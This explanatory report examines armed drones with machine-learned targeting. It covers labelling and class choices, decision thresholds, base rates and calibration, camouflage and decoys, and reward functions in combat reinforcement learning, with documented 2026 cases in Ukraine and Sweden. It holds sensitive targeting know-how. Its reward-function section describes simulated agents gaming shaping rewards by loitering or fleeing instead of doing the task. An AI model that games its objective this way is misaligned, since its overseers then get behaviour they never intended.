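# Military drones with learned targeting and the risk of misspecified kill objectives

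## Drones that recognise targets by machine learning

A military drone is an aircraft with no crew on board. Some armed drones carry bombs or missiles and return, while others carry an explosive charge and dive into the target. For most of their history, a person steered them over a radio link and picked the target by watching video from the drone. Some drones now do part of that work by learned targeting, which means finding, classifying or following targets with a model trained on data instead of hand-written rules.

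An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Such weapons predate learned targeting. The Israeli Harpy, in service since the 1990s, attacks radar transmitters whose positions were unknown at launch, according to InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі штучним інтелектом сам обрав ціль* (2026). It homes in on a radio signal that few civilian objects emit. Trucks and people emit no such signal, so a weapon that targets them has to tell them apart by how they look, and machine learning now does this. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, reports at least 24 models of loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find a target and then dive) in 16 countries. Their targets had widened from radars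 to armoured vehicles and individual people.

Every such drone has a kill objective, which in this report means whatever the drone is in effect built to maximise or decide when it attacks. Part of the objective may come from the labels on training images, part from a numerical setting, and part from the order that sent the drone out. There may be no single place where anyone has written down the whole objective, which is one reason it can differ from what a commander wants or the law allows.

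### One attack, from search to assessment

Suppose a scout drone and an attack drone are sent to find a mobile radar vehicle. People plan most of the search before take-off, setting the area, the kinds of target and the time. Once the scout is flying, a model analyses its camera images. A person may or may not be watching the same video.

Detection and classification usually happen together. The model draws a box around part of the image, assigns it a class such as "radar vehicle", and gives it a confidence score. *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), the Swedish software company Scaleout's account of its own tests, lists three target types: missile launcher vehicles, command vehicles and radar vehicles. A model with only these classes either leaves any other object unlabelled or misclassifies it as one of the three. The system treats a box as a target only if its score is above a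 set value, called the decision threshold.

Tracking links the boxes from one image to the next, so the software follows one vehicle instead of treating each image separately. It also estimates the vehicle's position on the ground. Scaleout reports that its combined estimates came within one or two metres of the true position, and that when a target disappeared from view, the drone flew to the target's last known position and kept searching. A person has little to do at this stage except notice if the track has jumped to a different object.

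The decision has two parts, which candidate to attack and whether to attack at all. Scaleout's software ranks the candidates by a weighted score and updates the list as new detections come in. Suppose such a formula multiplies the model's confidence by a priority that the planners set. A supply truck with confidence 0.9 and priority 2 scores 1.8, while a possible radar vehicle with confidence 0.5 and priority 5 scores 2.5 and goes to the top of the list. The planners might agree that a doubtful radar is worth more than a near-certain truck, but they might never have been asked.

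A person is most often involved in deciding whether to attack. In Nordic Defence Sector's *A dream come true*, the Danish maker Nordic Wing describes a scout drone that sends an image and a position to an attack drone. Once a person confirms, the attack drone locks on to the target in its own camera image and steers itself towards it. The company says its attack drones destroy themselves in the air if they cannot acquire the target or if they lose the radio link for long. This is the maker's description of the design, and it does not show how often the mechanism has worked.

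During the strike, the model steers the drone. The operator can at most call off the strike, and only if the communications link still works. The main reason for automating this phase is that jamming can break the link.

The last stage is assessment, when someone determines what the weapon hit. A drone that dives into its target destroys its own camera, so assessment usually requires a second aircraft and a person to examine the pictures. The five software modules that Scaleout describes run from reconnaissance to the final pursuit, and none of them covers assessment. This gap matters because a wrong kill objective would be most likely to be discovered at that stage.

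### Three jobs for a person

With a human "in the loop", the weapon strikes only when a person approves the attack. With a human "on the loop", the weapon attacks by default, but a supervisor can stop it. With a human "out of the loop", a person sets limits before launch, such as an area, a period and a list of target types, and has no further part in the attack. The last phrase is a little misleading, because someone still chose the limits.

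The human's role can change in mid-flight. If the radio link fails, a supervisor can no longer stop the drone, which may then be running on pre-set limits even though its software has not changed. Human approval can also become less meaningful without disappearing. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that "human in the loop" has been shifting from hands-on remote control towards someone pressing a "go" button with little insight into what the system is doing or why.

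### What the machine learns from

Supervised learning trains a model on labelled examples. People label each image with what it contains, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. The model then applies the same numbers to unlabelled images.

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, nearly always in a simulator at first, and a reward function scores the results. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more common, without using examples labelled with the correct answer.

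In both methods, the objective is the quantity that training increases or decreases. For a recogniser, it is roughly agreement with the labels, and for a program that learns by reward, it is the total score. Both are proxies, or measurable stand-ins for what people want.

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a model is trained and those in which it is used. Accuracy measured in training conditions may not carry over to use, and the drop may happen without any sign from the model. Scaleout says that arctic surroundings, camouflage and new kinds of target all degrade a fixed model over time, and that heavy fog gave its own detectors trouble in the Swedish tests. Its response is to retrain the model quickly. According to 24 Канал's *Шведський стартап розробив малу ШІ-модель для автономного розпізнавання й атаки цілей дронами* (2026), a model trained in the desert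 can be adapted to a city within a day. That claim does not establish how much testing could be done in the same day.

### Seeing wrongly and seeking the wrong thing

Misidentification is an error of perception, in which the drone has the right objective but its model misclassifies an object. For example, a drone ordered to attack rocket launchers might attack a tractor towing a pipe because its model classified the tractor as a launcher.

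Misspecification is a gap between the objective given to a system and what its makers or users intend. For example, a drone has orders to attack army trucks, but the people who labelled its training images put all army trucks into one class, including those that serve as ambulances. The model correctly recognises an army ambulance as an army truck, so the drone attacks a vehicle that its commander never meant to hit and that the law of war protects.

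The two failures can look identical from outside, because both can leave a burnt vehicle that should not have been attacked. More images and a better camera will help the first drone, but they will only make the second drone find ambulances more reliably. The second drone will also get a perfect score on an accuracy test that uses the same labels, because the test contains the same omission as the training.

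### What makes an attack indiscriminate

The law of war has its own category here, and it does not line up neatly with either kind of error. Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, prohibits indiscriminate attacks. Article 51(4), whose text is in Crimes of War's *Art 51*, defines them in three parts:

- (a) attacks "not directed at a specific military objective". A commander who launches a drone over a town in the hope that it will find something worth hitting comes close to this.
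- (b) attacks with a method or means of combat that cannot be directed at such an objective. A recogniser that cannot tell army trucks from farm trucks in the place where its users send it would raise the question.
- (c) attacks with a method or means of combat whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires. The classic worry is blast or fire that spreads, but a drone that keeps searching after it has drifted out of its area might belong here too.

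In each case the attack must also be of a kind that strikes military objectives and civilians without distinction. In *Rule 12*, the International Committee of the Red Cross treats the definition as customary law in both civil wars and wars between states.

The definition depends on how people direct an attack and what the weapon can do, not on how many civilians die. A single misidentification in an otherwise well-aimed strike would not normally meet it. A misspecified kill objective is more worrying under part (b), because every copy of the software has the same gap wherever its users send it. Deliberately aiming at civilians is a separate offence under paragraph 2 of the same article.

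### What is flying in late 2026

By far the most common use of learned targeting in Ukraine is guidance for the last part of the flight. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, says that an operator chooses the target, and machine vision then locks on and finishes the approach. By that account, neither side had used machine vision at scale for anything else until this year. Auterion, which supplies guidance computers for strike drones, says it has delivered more than 30,000 kits for Ukraine, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test*. The company says the kits steer a drone towards a target that the operator has selected, according to Army Recognition's *Auterion's AI swarm drone strike test signals the future battlefield*. Both statements come from the maker, and the delivery figure does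 not show how many kits have been used. Resilience Media reports that lone operators still mostly fly small first-person-view drones in Ukraine one at a time.

Some fielded drones can select a target as well as finish an approach. Soldiers of Ukraine's Khartiia brigade said in March that they use the Bumblebee, a drone from Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat. Its software picks a target from a stored set of types, locks on and guides the drone to the hit, with or without a pilot, according to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026). What users let a drone do is much harder to establish from public sources than what it can do. Ukraine's defence ministry currently prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify targets at the end, according to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* The weapons scholar McAuliffe (2026) writes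 in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* that, as of September, both sides were using semi-autonomous drones in combat, and that a battlefield of fully autonomous ones was not yet here but was plausible within a few years.

Reports of drones that search and strike with no operator predate this war. In 2021 a United Nations panel of experts on Libya wrote that the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, was among the weapons that hunted retreating troops there the year before, and described it as programmed to attack without a data link. The panel did not show that the drones were in an autonomous mode at the time or name anyone they had killed, though headlines announced the first kill by an autonomous weapon. The manufacturer said that an operator has to choose the target. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list the Kargu-2 as deployed in Libya and able to recognise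 individual people by their faces, but they also warn that governments and makers are often vague about whether anyone has used autonomous modes in operations. The case is best read as the deployment of a drone capable of autonomous attack, without proof that this capability was used.

Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone engineer, told New Scientist that about two years ago ten quadcopters flew towards Russian positions near Bakhmut with no link to any operator and no video coming back. "Everything it sees will be killed", he said. Operators who flew other drones into the area afterwards found that the attack had hit a couple of soldiers and a truck. UNITED24 Media described his statements in August as the only evidence that soldiers have died this way. The account rests on the testimony of one man who works in the industry. If his description is accurate, the kill objective was extremely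 crude. Only the choice of place and time protected people who were not lawful targets, and nothing in his account suggests that the drones could have spared a wounded or surrendering soldier.

The best-documented case is Russian. On 3 July 2026 Zakharchenko (2026), in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia*, reported large numbers of AI-controlled Molniya drones over Zaporizhzhia. Three days later one of them exploded near a petrol station in the city and killed a 19-year-old student and two men, aged 41 and 48. Ukrainian investigators believe an operator had programmed it to fly to that station and pick its final target on arrival. It had reportedly learned to recognise propane tanks, but it never reached them because it failed to get round a nearby building, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian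 AI-controlled drone* (2026).

The physical evidence is decent. Meduza lists drones with cameras but no antennas, a group of about six that sent out no radio signals, and small Nvidia computers in the wreckage. The stored data were unencrypted, so experts could examine terrain images and code that, they said, showed the kinds of target the system had learned to attack. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules were its own. However, the findings come from one side in the war, and the published photographs do not include the wreck of the drone that killed the three. A missing antenna also shows only that nobody was steering, not what, if anything, the recogniser had picked out in the last seconds.

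If the reports are accurate, the deaths in Zaporizhzhia fit neither of the two errors above. Nobody has suggested that the drone mistook a person for a tank, and its objective seems to have matched what its users wanted, but it hit a building on the way to a petrol station in the city. Whether the petrol station was a lawful target is a question about the people who chose it.

Ukraine is running its own trials in occupied Crimea of systems that select targets independently, according to its former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov. Meduza knew of no reported deaths from them in August.

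The Swedish test that made news in September 2026 took place in January, at a three-day demonstration that the arms maker BAE Systems Bofors held in Karlskoga. A small drone called ALMA, running Scaleout's software, detected several objects on a snowy range, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and released an explosive. Nobody intervened between launch and strike, but people had set the parameters and pressed the start button, and a pilot stood by throughout with a working link. The test therefore counts as supervision in the sense given above. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reports that the drone also depended on a map that a person had drawn.

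It is well documented that the demonstration took place, but the details of the strike are less so. InternetUA notes that BAE's own press release does not mention a hit. Scaleout's February account of a strike demonstration at Karlskoga names a different airframe and different vehicle types, so it may describe another flight. The headlines understated the importance of the boundary that people drew on the map around the test range. The software only has to choose among the vehicles inside that boundary, whereas over a town the same ranking would first have to exclude almost everything in view.

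The recognisers in these accounts look for fixed lists of things, such as propane tanks, radar vehicles or a stored set of target types, which is typical of supervised learning from labelled images. Most fielded drones with learned targeting appear to have been trained this way, but makers publish little about training, so this is inferred from what the drones do. Learning from reward is used mainly in simulation and research, and its best-known military use is air combat. AI pilots have flown real aircraft. *Saab tests in-house AI agent in Gripen E beyond-visual-range trials* (Singsit, 2026) reported in November that Saab had flown one on a Gripen E fighter in trials of combat beyond visual range. However Saab trained it, those trials tested flying and tactics, which is a very different task from finding a truck with a cheap drone. Very few of the drones over Ukraine, therefore, learned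 to kill by collecting points. Their kill objective is set mostly by how people labelled the training images, where they set the threshold, and where they sent the drone.

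## Training a target recogniser: labels, thresholds and base rates

A recogniser trained on labelled images has no reward function. Its kill objective comes from how people choose the classes, label the images, weight each kind of mistake in training, and set the decision threshold. Different people may make these choices months apart, and some may be academics who never expected anyone to use their dataset in a weapon.

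### Which classes exist

*Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums* (Shuvo, Panth et al., 2026) lists seven classes in KIIT-MiTA, a set of 1,700 drone images of military scenes: artillery, missile, radar, multiple rocket launcher, soldier, tank and vehicle. There is no class for a civilian, a medic or someone surrendering, so a detector trained on this set might label a farmer in a field as a soldier. Training teaches a detector to ignore unlabelled things only if similar things appear in the images, and images of military scenes may contain few farmers.

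Tanks and artillery have their own classes, so "vehicle" presumably means army trucks and the like, but a pickup with a family in it is also a vehicle. If a planner puts "vehicle" on the target list, the drone can classify the pickup correctly and still attack it.

Adding classes helps only with the objects they cover. Suppose a list has separate classes for civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. Family cars then have a correct label, and a tester can count how often the model mislabels them. But no class covers a grocer's lorry, so the closest match is probably "military truck".

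A distinction recorded in the training labels can also be lost later. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested public detection models on military footage. One of the public image collections used to train those models has separate classes for ambulances and fire trucks. The researchers mapped both to a single class, "vehicle", along with cars, cranes, hot-air balloons and tanks. This was reasonable, because models trained on civilian pictures have no class for a tank. They also say that a human operator would have to judge the threat from each detected vehicle, and that they did not intend the models for operational use. But a fielded system that used the same mapping to select targets would treat ambulances as a target type.

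### Who labels, and by what rule

Shuvo and colleagues describe the labelling of KIIT-MiTA as careful, but they give no rule for who counts as a soldier. An annotator working from drone images would probably go by clothing, a visible weapon or other soldiers nearby. A hunter in camouflage trousers could then be labelled a soldier because of his clothes, or a policeman because of his gun. Probably nobody wrote down the rule the annotators followed, but it is now the model's working definition of a soldier.

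In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) labelled vehicles in videos from Ukraine by function, such as armoured personnel carrier, military truck or self-propelled artillery. These labels are sensible for many purposes, but they do not distinguish a truck carrying shells from one carrying wounded men.

Sometimes another model does part of the labelling. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) had a detector draw boxes on artificially altered images of vehicles and kept the boxes that scored above 0.35. People then checked the results and corrected false or missing boxes. This saves a lot of work, but the next model also learns from any mistakes the checkers miss.

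Annotators' habits also affect accuracy scores. In the footage that Liezenga and colleagues used, annotators included the gun barrel in the boxes they drew around tanks. Models trained on civilian pictures left the barrel out and scored lower as a result, though the difference hardly matters to a commander who wants to know whether a tank is there.

### How training weighs a miss against a false alarm

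During training, each wrong or low-confidence answer adds a penalty, and the procedure adjusts the model to reduce the total. Engineers can give missed targets and false alarms different weights, w_miss and w_false. If the model gives an object the score s, a common method adds w_miss × (−log s) to the total when the object is a real target and w_false × (−log(1 − s)) when it is not.

Suppose that among objects with a certain appearance, a fraction q are real targets. The score that makes the average penalty smallest is then

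s = w_miss × q / (w_miss × q + w_false × (1 − q))

With equal weights, s = q, so the score is the true probability. If a miss instead weighs five times as much as a false alarm (an invented figure), an object with an even chance of being a target gets a score of 5/6, or about 0.83. The score is higher because someone decided that misses matter more, not because of an error in image recognition.

Engineers have ordinary reasons to give missed targets more weight than false alarms in training. Targets may be rare in the training images, and a model trained with equal weights may then find hardly any of them. Showing the model the target images more often has much the same effect. Either way, the score already reflects a judgement about how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, and the officer who later sets the threshold may not know that.

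### The threshold as a price

Let p be the probability that an object is a valid target, C_false the cost of striking something that is not one, and C_miss the cost of letting a real target go. If the drone attacks, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. If it holds back, the expected cost is p × C_miss. Attacking is the cheaper choice when p × C_miss is larger than (1 − p) × C_false, which rearranges to

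p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a false strike and a miss count as equally bad, the threshold is 0.50. If a false strike counts as 20 times worse than a miss, the threshold is 20/21, or about 0.95, and at 100 times worse it is about 0.99. The threshold depends only on the ratio, and the ratios used here are invented for illustration.

Running the formula backwards is more revealing. A threshold of t implies that a false strike is t / (1 − t) times as bad as a miss. Setting a drone to attack at 0.50 therefore implies that killing the wrong person is no worse than letting a truck drive away, even if nobody involved believes that. The 0.35 that Stein and colleagues used for drawing boxes would imply that a false box is about half as bad as a missed one. That ratio is reasonable when a person will check the boxes, but it would be appalling as the basis for a weapon's attack threshold.

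The formula allows only two choices, although a drone with enough battery could often circle and look again. It also uses the same C_false for every false strike, although a near miss beside a school is far more serious than one in an empty field. Finally, it needs someone to put a number on C_false. Commanders may well prefer not to, but any threshold they set implies one.

### When a score of 0.95 does not mean 95%

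The rule works only if the score can be used as p. A model is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so about 95 in 100 of the objects it scores at 0.95 are real targets. Neural networks are often overconfident unless someone corrects their scores after training.

Suppose that objects scoring 0.95, the threshold used above, are real targets only 70% of the time (another invented figure). If a false strike is 20 times worse than a miss, the expected harm is 0.30 × 20 = 6 from attacking and 0.70 × 1 = 0.7 from holding back. The drone still attacks, although this carries more than eight times the expected harm of holding back. The threshold is correct for the stated harms, and the model may even rank objects in the right order.

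To check calibration, engineers group objects by score and count how many in each group were real targets. They need to know what each object was, ideally using objects from the place where the drone will fly. That information is scarce in war, especially when nobody checks what the drone hit.

Researchers mostly report mean average precision (mAP), which is higher when a detector scores real objects above false ones. A box counts as correct only if it overlaps the annotator's box closely enough. Halving every score would ruin the calibration but leave the order, and therefore the mAP, unchanged. A commander therefore can't use a high mAP to work out what share of the objects scored above 0.95 are civilians.

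### How rare the targets are

Precision, the share of flagged targets that are real, depends heavily on how common real targets are. In an invented example, a drone searches a town of 10,000 people, of whom 100 are fighters. Its recogniser detects 95% of the fighters and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It therefore flags 95 fighters and 495 other people, so about 16% of the 590 people flagged are fighters.

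This recogniser is 95% accurate, but a drone that attacked the first person it flagged would have an 84% chance of hitting someone who was not a fighter. If people review the flags before any attack, they have to check 590 of them, most of which are wrong.

Finding all 100 fighters would raise the recogniser's precision only to 17%, whereas cutting its false-alarm rate to 0.5% would raise precision to about 66%. To reach the 95% required by the 20-to-1 threshold, the recogniser could wrongly flag only about one civilian in 2,000.

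The example also shows how calibration can fail without any change to the model. Suppose engineers calibrate the model on a test set in which half the people are fighters, so that a score of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1 that a person is a fighter. In the town, the starting odds are 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 1, so the same score means odds of 19 to 99, which is again a probability of about 16%. The score would meet a threshold of 0.95, but the drone would be wrong about five times out of six.

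With the same two error rates, other places give very different results. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Scene | Objects searched | Real targets | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters among the people of a town | 10,000 | 100 | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| Army trucks on a shared supply road | 1,000 | 200 | 190 | 40 | 83% |
| Tanks on a front line | 200 | 180 | 171 | 1 | 99% |

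The last row is the strongest case for learned targeting. On a stretch of front that civilians have left, nearly every large armoured vehicle is military, and few civilian objects look like a tank, so the real false alarm rate might be well under 5%. A recogniser could plausibly do as well there as a tired operator with a bad video link. The main worry would be whose tank it is, since Russia and Ukraine both use the T-72 and a class called "tank" does not distinguish between the two sides' vehicles.

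So a commander's choice of where to send the drone can affect precision more than any improvement the engineers are likely to make. For the same reason, high precision on the front line is poor evidence that the drone will be precise in a town.

False alarms probably don't fall evenly on everyone who is not a target, though the arithmetic assumes they do. Reifschneider (2026), in *When appearance and motion disagree*, studied a shore defence against uncrewed attack boats disguised as ordinary vessels. The checks raised a false alarm on 4.9% of harmless traffic overall, but on 12.3% of recreational boats. A 5% average over a town could hide a similar difference, with young men or people carrying tools falsely flagged far more often than average.

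### A soldier who has stopped fighting

Even a perfectly calibrated "soldier" class can fail to match the legal category of lawful target, because under the law of war that category depends partly on what a person is doing, which can change while their clothing stays the same. A soldier who clearly surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight is protected, as long as they make no hostile move. A civilian loses protection while taking a direct part in the fighting.

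Suppose a soldier is bleeding, so he drops his rifle and sits down against a wall. The label "soldier" is still accurate, and his uniform and outline in the image have hardly changed, but nobody may attack him now.

*A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) notes that most protected people carry no emblem and have to be recognised by their condition, such as surrendering, wounded or unarmed. It argues that autonomous weapons should do this themselves, which would move the burden from the person who needs protection to the attacker. That seems fair in principle, but, as the paper also notes, it is difficult to tell these people from soldiers lying in ambush; a man lying still in a ditch could be wounded or waiting to attack.

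Research on helping casualties gives some idea of how hard it is to assess injuries from the air. *ATRACT* (Ahmad, Pina and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that helps medics assess wounded soldiers from a distance by combining drone video of posture and behaviour with heart rate, breathing and movement data from body-worn sensors. An attacking drone would have no such sensor data from enemy soldiers, so it would have to rely on the video alone.

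*Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) is more hopeful, rating the recognition of protective symbols, protected places, basic signs of surrender and possibly people out of action as ranging from easy to difficult, "but not impossible". Its worked example uses a standard detector to find the markings on the tents and trucks of a mobile military hospital. This supports only the easy end of the range, because a wounded person gives a detector nothing comparable to a red cross, which is a fixed shape painted to be seen.

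Conduct can sometimes be measured. In Reifschneider's tests, a check on how fast a vessel was closing on the site it might attack flagged 94–95% of disguised boats making a direct run at 15–20 knots from within four nautical miles, while a check on speed alone flagged 12%. A single number can capture a direct run, but surrender can be raised hands, a white cloth, a dropped weapon or a slow walk towards the drone, and training images of it are likely to be rare. A "surrendering" class would also give soldiers a reason to fake surrender, and every faked surrender would add pressure to make the class harder to trigger.

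### Recognisers under changed conditions

The discussion so far assumes fixed error rates, but they vary with the weather, the terrain and the camera. Much of the recent publicly available evidence on this comes from TNO, a Dutch research organisation, and its partners, so it is narrower than the number of papers suggests.

Liezenga and colleagues tested eight families of public models on the STORE dataset, which contains 3,316 frames from 80 videos recorded at military and testing sites in France and Norway. The footage includes snow, rain and trees that partly hide the objects. The best model reached an average precision of 29.3%. No model scored above 10% on a stricter version of the measure for small objects seen from the air (under about 32 by 32 pixels).

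These models had never trained on military footage, so a system fielded by an arms maker would probably score higher. The study can't separate the effects of viewpoint and site, because every aerial frame came from the French site and every ground-level frame from the snowy Norwegian one. After retraining on drone pictures of Chinese cities and suburbs, one model's score on aerial frames rose from 18.7% to 25.8%, while its score on ground-level frames fell from 29.7% to 21.9%. Adapting a recogniser to one setting can make it worse in another, and tests in the first setting alone would not reveal the decline.

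Stein and colleagues isolated the effect of camouflage more cleanly. They trained a detector on 360 pictures of 15 types of uncamouflaged military vehicle. It scored 86.6 mAP out of 100 on test pictures of uncamouflaged vehicles, but 56.8 on 303 pictures of camouflaged ones. Foliage lowered the score most (to 54.1), followed by netting (60.4), because both break up the outline. Multi-spectral camouflage, which mostly changes the surface and leaves the shape visible, lowered it less (to 75.4), though the researchers could test it on only four vehicle types.

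The pictures were mostly close-ups taken from the ground, in which the vehicle was still easy to see. The detector's main difficulty was telling similar types apart. Such errors are mostly harmless to civilians, but the types included both the Russian T-90 and the German-built Leopard 2 that Ukraine uses, and confusing those two could lead to an attack on one's own side. Adding artificially camouflaged pictures to the training set raised the score to 69.9 at best, a real improvement but still well short of 86.6.

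Alblas and colleagues ran a much smaller test on war footage, using one classifier on 289 vehicle images from three public videos from Ukraine. It was right 81% of the time on the first video, 45% on the second and 88% on the third, and they attribute the differences to video quality. The sample is small and the classifier had no special training for the task, so the exact figures don't matter much. But anyone who had tested it only on the first and third videos would have expected accuracy above 80% on the second.

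Shuvo and colleagues report similar scores for simulated night vision, thermal vision and haze, but they trained a separate model for each condition, so their results don't show how much performance drops in conditions a model wasn't trained on. Their thermal images are also ordinary photographs with the colours changed, and contain no information about heat. Precision ranged from 62% in simulated haze to 75% on the recoloured thermal images, so at least a quarter of the detections were wrong even under familiar conditions.

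### Zebra trucks and rubber tanks

An enemy may deliberately disguise its vehicles to fool a recogniser. In June 2026, as Ukraine stepped up AI-assisted strikes on Russian supply vehicles, Russian trucks began to appear in bold black and white stripes. Todd Humphreys, a researcher at the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory, said that the paint pushes a truck "out of distribution", meaning that it no longer resembles the training images (*Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones*, 2026). He expected any one pattern to work only until someone retrained the classifier on thousands of striped vehicles. The experts Chapple consulted for *Zebra Trucks* also expected such patterns to stop working soon.

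It is uncertain whether the stripes work. A Ukrainian officer quoted by United24 Media said that the paint would not stop his side from burning the trucks. He has an obvious reason to say so, but he may be right, particularly if a person is choosing the target. The British defence institute RUSI said in *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) that the answer depends on the quality of the sensors and algorithms and on whether the drone also has a thermal camera.

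Decoys work the opposite way, by giving the recogniser something that fits its classes. *Russische Attrappen im Ukraine-Krieg* (Brüggmann, 2026) reports that China is supplying Russia with growing numbers of inflatable models of military equipment to attract Ukrainian drones. Russian forces have also set up mock air-defence positions with mannequins along roads in occupied territory, according to *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* (Militarnyi, 2026). The aim is to make the other side waste ammunition on dummies, according to *Russia ‘uses dummy soldiers’ to fool Ukrainian drones* (Miller, 2026).

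None of these reports measures how often a recogniser mistakes a decoy for a real target. Maurin (2026), who served at a command post in Pokrovsk, now runs a company that makes decoys and so has an interest in promoting them. Yet in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* he calls their effect on automated classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result". He also expects a system trained on confirmed examples to recognise a fake it has encountered before.

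A drone that blows up a rubber tank in a field wastes its charge but probably hurts nobody. Attacking a mannequin beside a road that civilians still use is more dangerous, because a passing car could be within range of the blast. The greater risk to civilians may come from how an army responds to camouflage. If new paint lowered the scores of the army trucks on the supply road in the table, the drones would start to miss them. The quickest remedy would be to lower the threshold. If this brought detection back to 95% but raised the false alarm rate from 5% to 20%, the drones would flag 190 army trucks and 160 other vehicles, and precision would fall from 83% to 54%. A commander who counted only the trucks destroyed would see that number return to its old level and conclude that the problem was fixed.

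## Reward functions for combat and what they leave out

Much of the published research on automated combat trains systems by rewarding them with points, though very few of the drones over Ukraine learned this way. Planning software that matches weapons to targets also maximises a score. A reward function is easier to check than a set of labelled images, because the objective is written down and anyone with the formula can look for what is missing.

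### How an agent learns to fight

Researchers call the learning program an agent. At short intervals, it receives the state of a simulated fight, including positions, speeds and remaining ammunition, and picks an action, such as a turn or a shot. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy, which starts close to random and shifts towards actions that score well. After very many fights, the agent can beat expert pilots.

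A generic combat reward is a weighted sum:

R = w₁ × targets destroyed − w₂ × own losses − w₃ × minutes taken − w₄ × ammunition used

The weights in a reward function set exchange rates between outcomes. If destroying a target adds 10 points and losing a drone subtracts 4 (invented numbers), the agent will learn to give up two drones for a target but not three. Armies that judge units by kill counts set similar rates for people. Any outcome without a term in the function has a weight of zero, so if a village burns down during the fight, the reward stays the same unless the fire delays the drone or makes it use more ammunition.

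An untrained agent flying at random almost never destroys anything, so the reward function R gives it very little to learn from. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem in a simulated dogfight, where an aircraft scores only by pointing its nose almost exactly at a nearby opponent. Designers usually add shaping terms, which are small rewards for intermediate steps such as turning towards the enemy. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) warns that shaping is prone to encourage unintended behaviour.

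*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a mathematical example. An agent can stay at a stepping stone and collect a small reward at every step, or go on to the real goal, which gives a large reward once and then leaves the agent in an ordinary state for a very long time. Staying at the stepping stone yields a higher average reward, so the agent never leaves. The equivalent in a dogfight would be an aircraft that stays behind its enemy indefinitely without firing.

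*LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive NPC Behavior in Multi-Agent Combat Games* (2026) rewarded computer-controlled fighters in a video game for staying close to an opponent, but also included a retreat term. At its original size, the retreat term could cancel the reward for closeness, and in some episodes both sides ran away from each other without fighting. The designers halved the weights. *An Imitative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Pursuit-Lock-Launch Missions* (2024) closes a loophole in the dogfight reward formula itself by rewarding the use of a missile to bring down an opponent, but not ramming.

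### What the published formulas count

The reward functions for air combat are much alike. In *DRG-MAPPO* (2026), agents gain points for winning and for each kill, and lose points for defeat and for their own deaths. Other terms cover pointing at a nearby enemy, incoming threats and the edge of the combat area. *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (2026) also scores the outcome, pointing and distance, and missile threats. The simulator *BVR Sim* (2026) offers more terms, including altitude, speed, survival, missile evasion and a penalty for firing twice at the same target. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026) scores geometry for the whole team, so a pair of aircraft earns a reward when it points at enemies that are pointing away.

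Some designers use the reward to impose limits. In *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an agent that shoots down two opponents and then hits the boundary ends with a negative score, because the penalty for leaving the area is so heavy. The kill reward also depends on how much ammunition is left.

*Intent-Context Synergy Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous UAV Decision-Making in Air Combat* (2026) rewards a combat drone for making progress towards its destination and reaching it, and penalises exposure to enemy radar, leaving the area and failure. For defence, *Embedded Mean Field Reinforcement Learning for Perimeter-defense Game* (2025) scores interceptions, time, distance to the attacker and collisions between defenders. In *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* (2025),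 the agent loses points only when an attacking drone gets through, in proportion to the drone's explosive power and the value of the zone it hits.

None of these formulas has a term for civilians harmed by the agent's own weapons. That is a sensible simplification for a duel between fighter jets at altitude, but less so for ground combat in towns where people live. *Localized Observation Abstraction Using Piecewise Linear Spatial Decay for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies a ground wargame whose reward balances defeating the enemy and occupying urban hexagons against preserving the agent's own force.

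*HASARD* (2025), a game benchmark, is a rare exception. Its Collateral Damage task counts the neutral entities an agent eliminates. The count is separate from the reward, so researchers can limit it instead of trading it against points. Adding bystanders to a simulation is therefore not technically hard, at least in a game whose code identifies the neutral characters.

Uncertainty does appear, but mostly about where things are and whether a shot will hit. Weapon-target assignment is the problem of deciding which weapons to fire at which targets. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026) sets out its standard objective, the expected damage:

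expected damage = sum over targets of value × (1 − probability that every shot misses)

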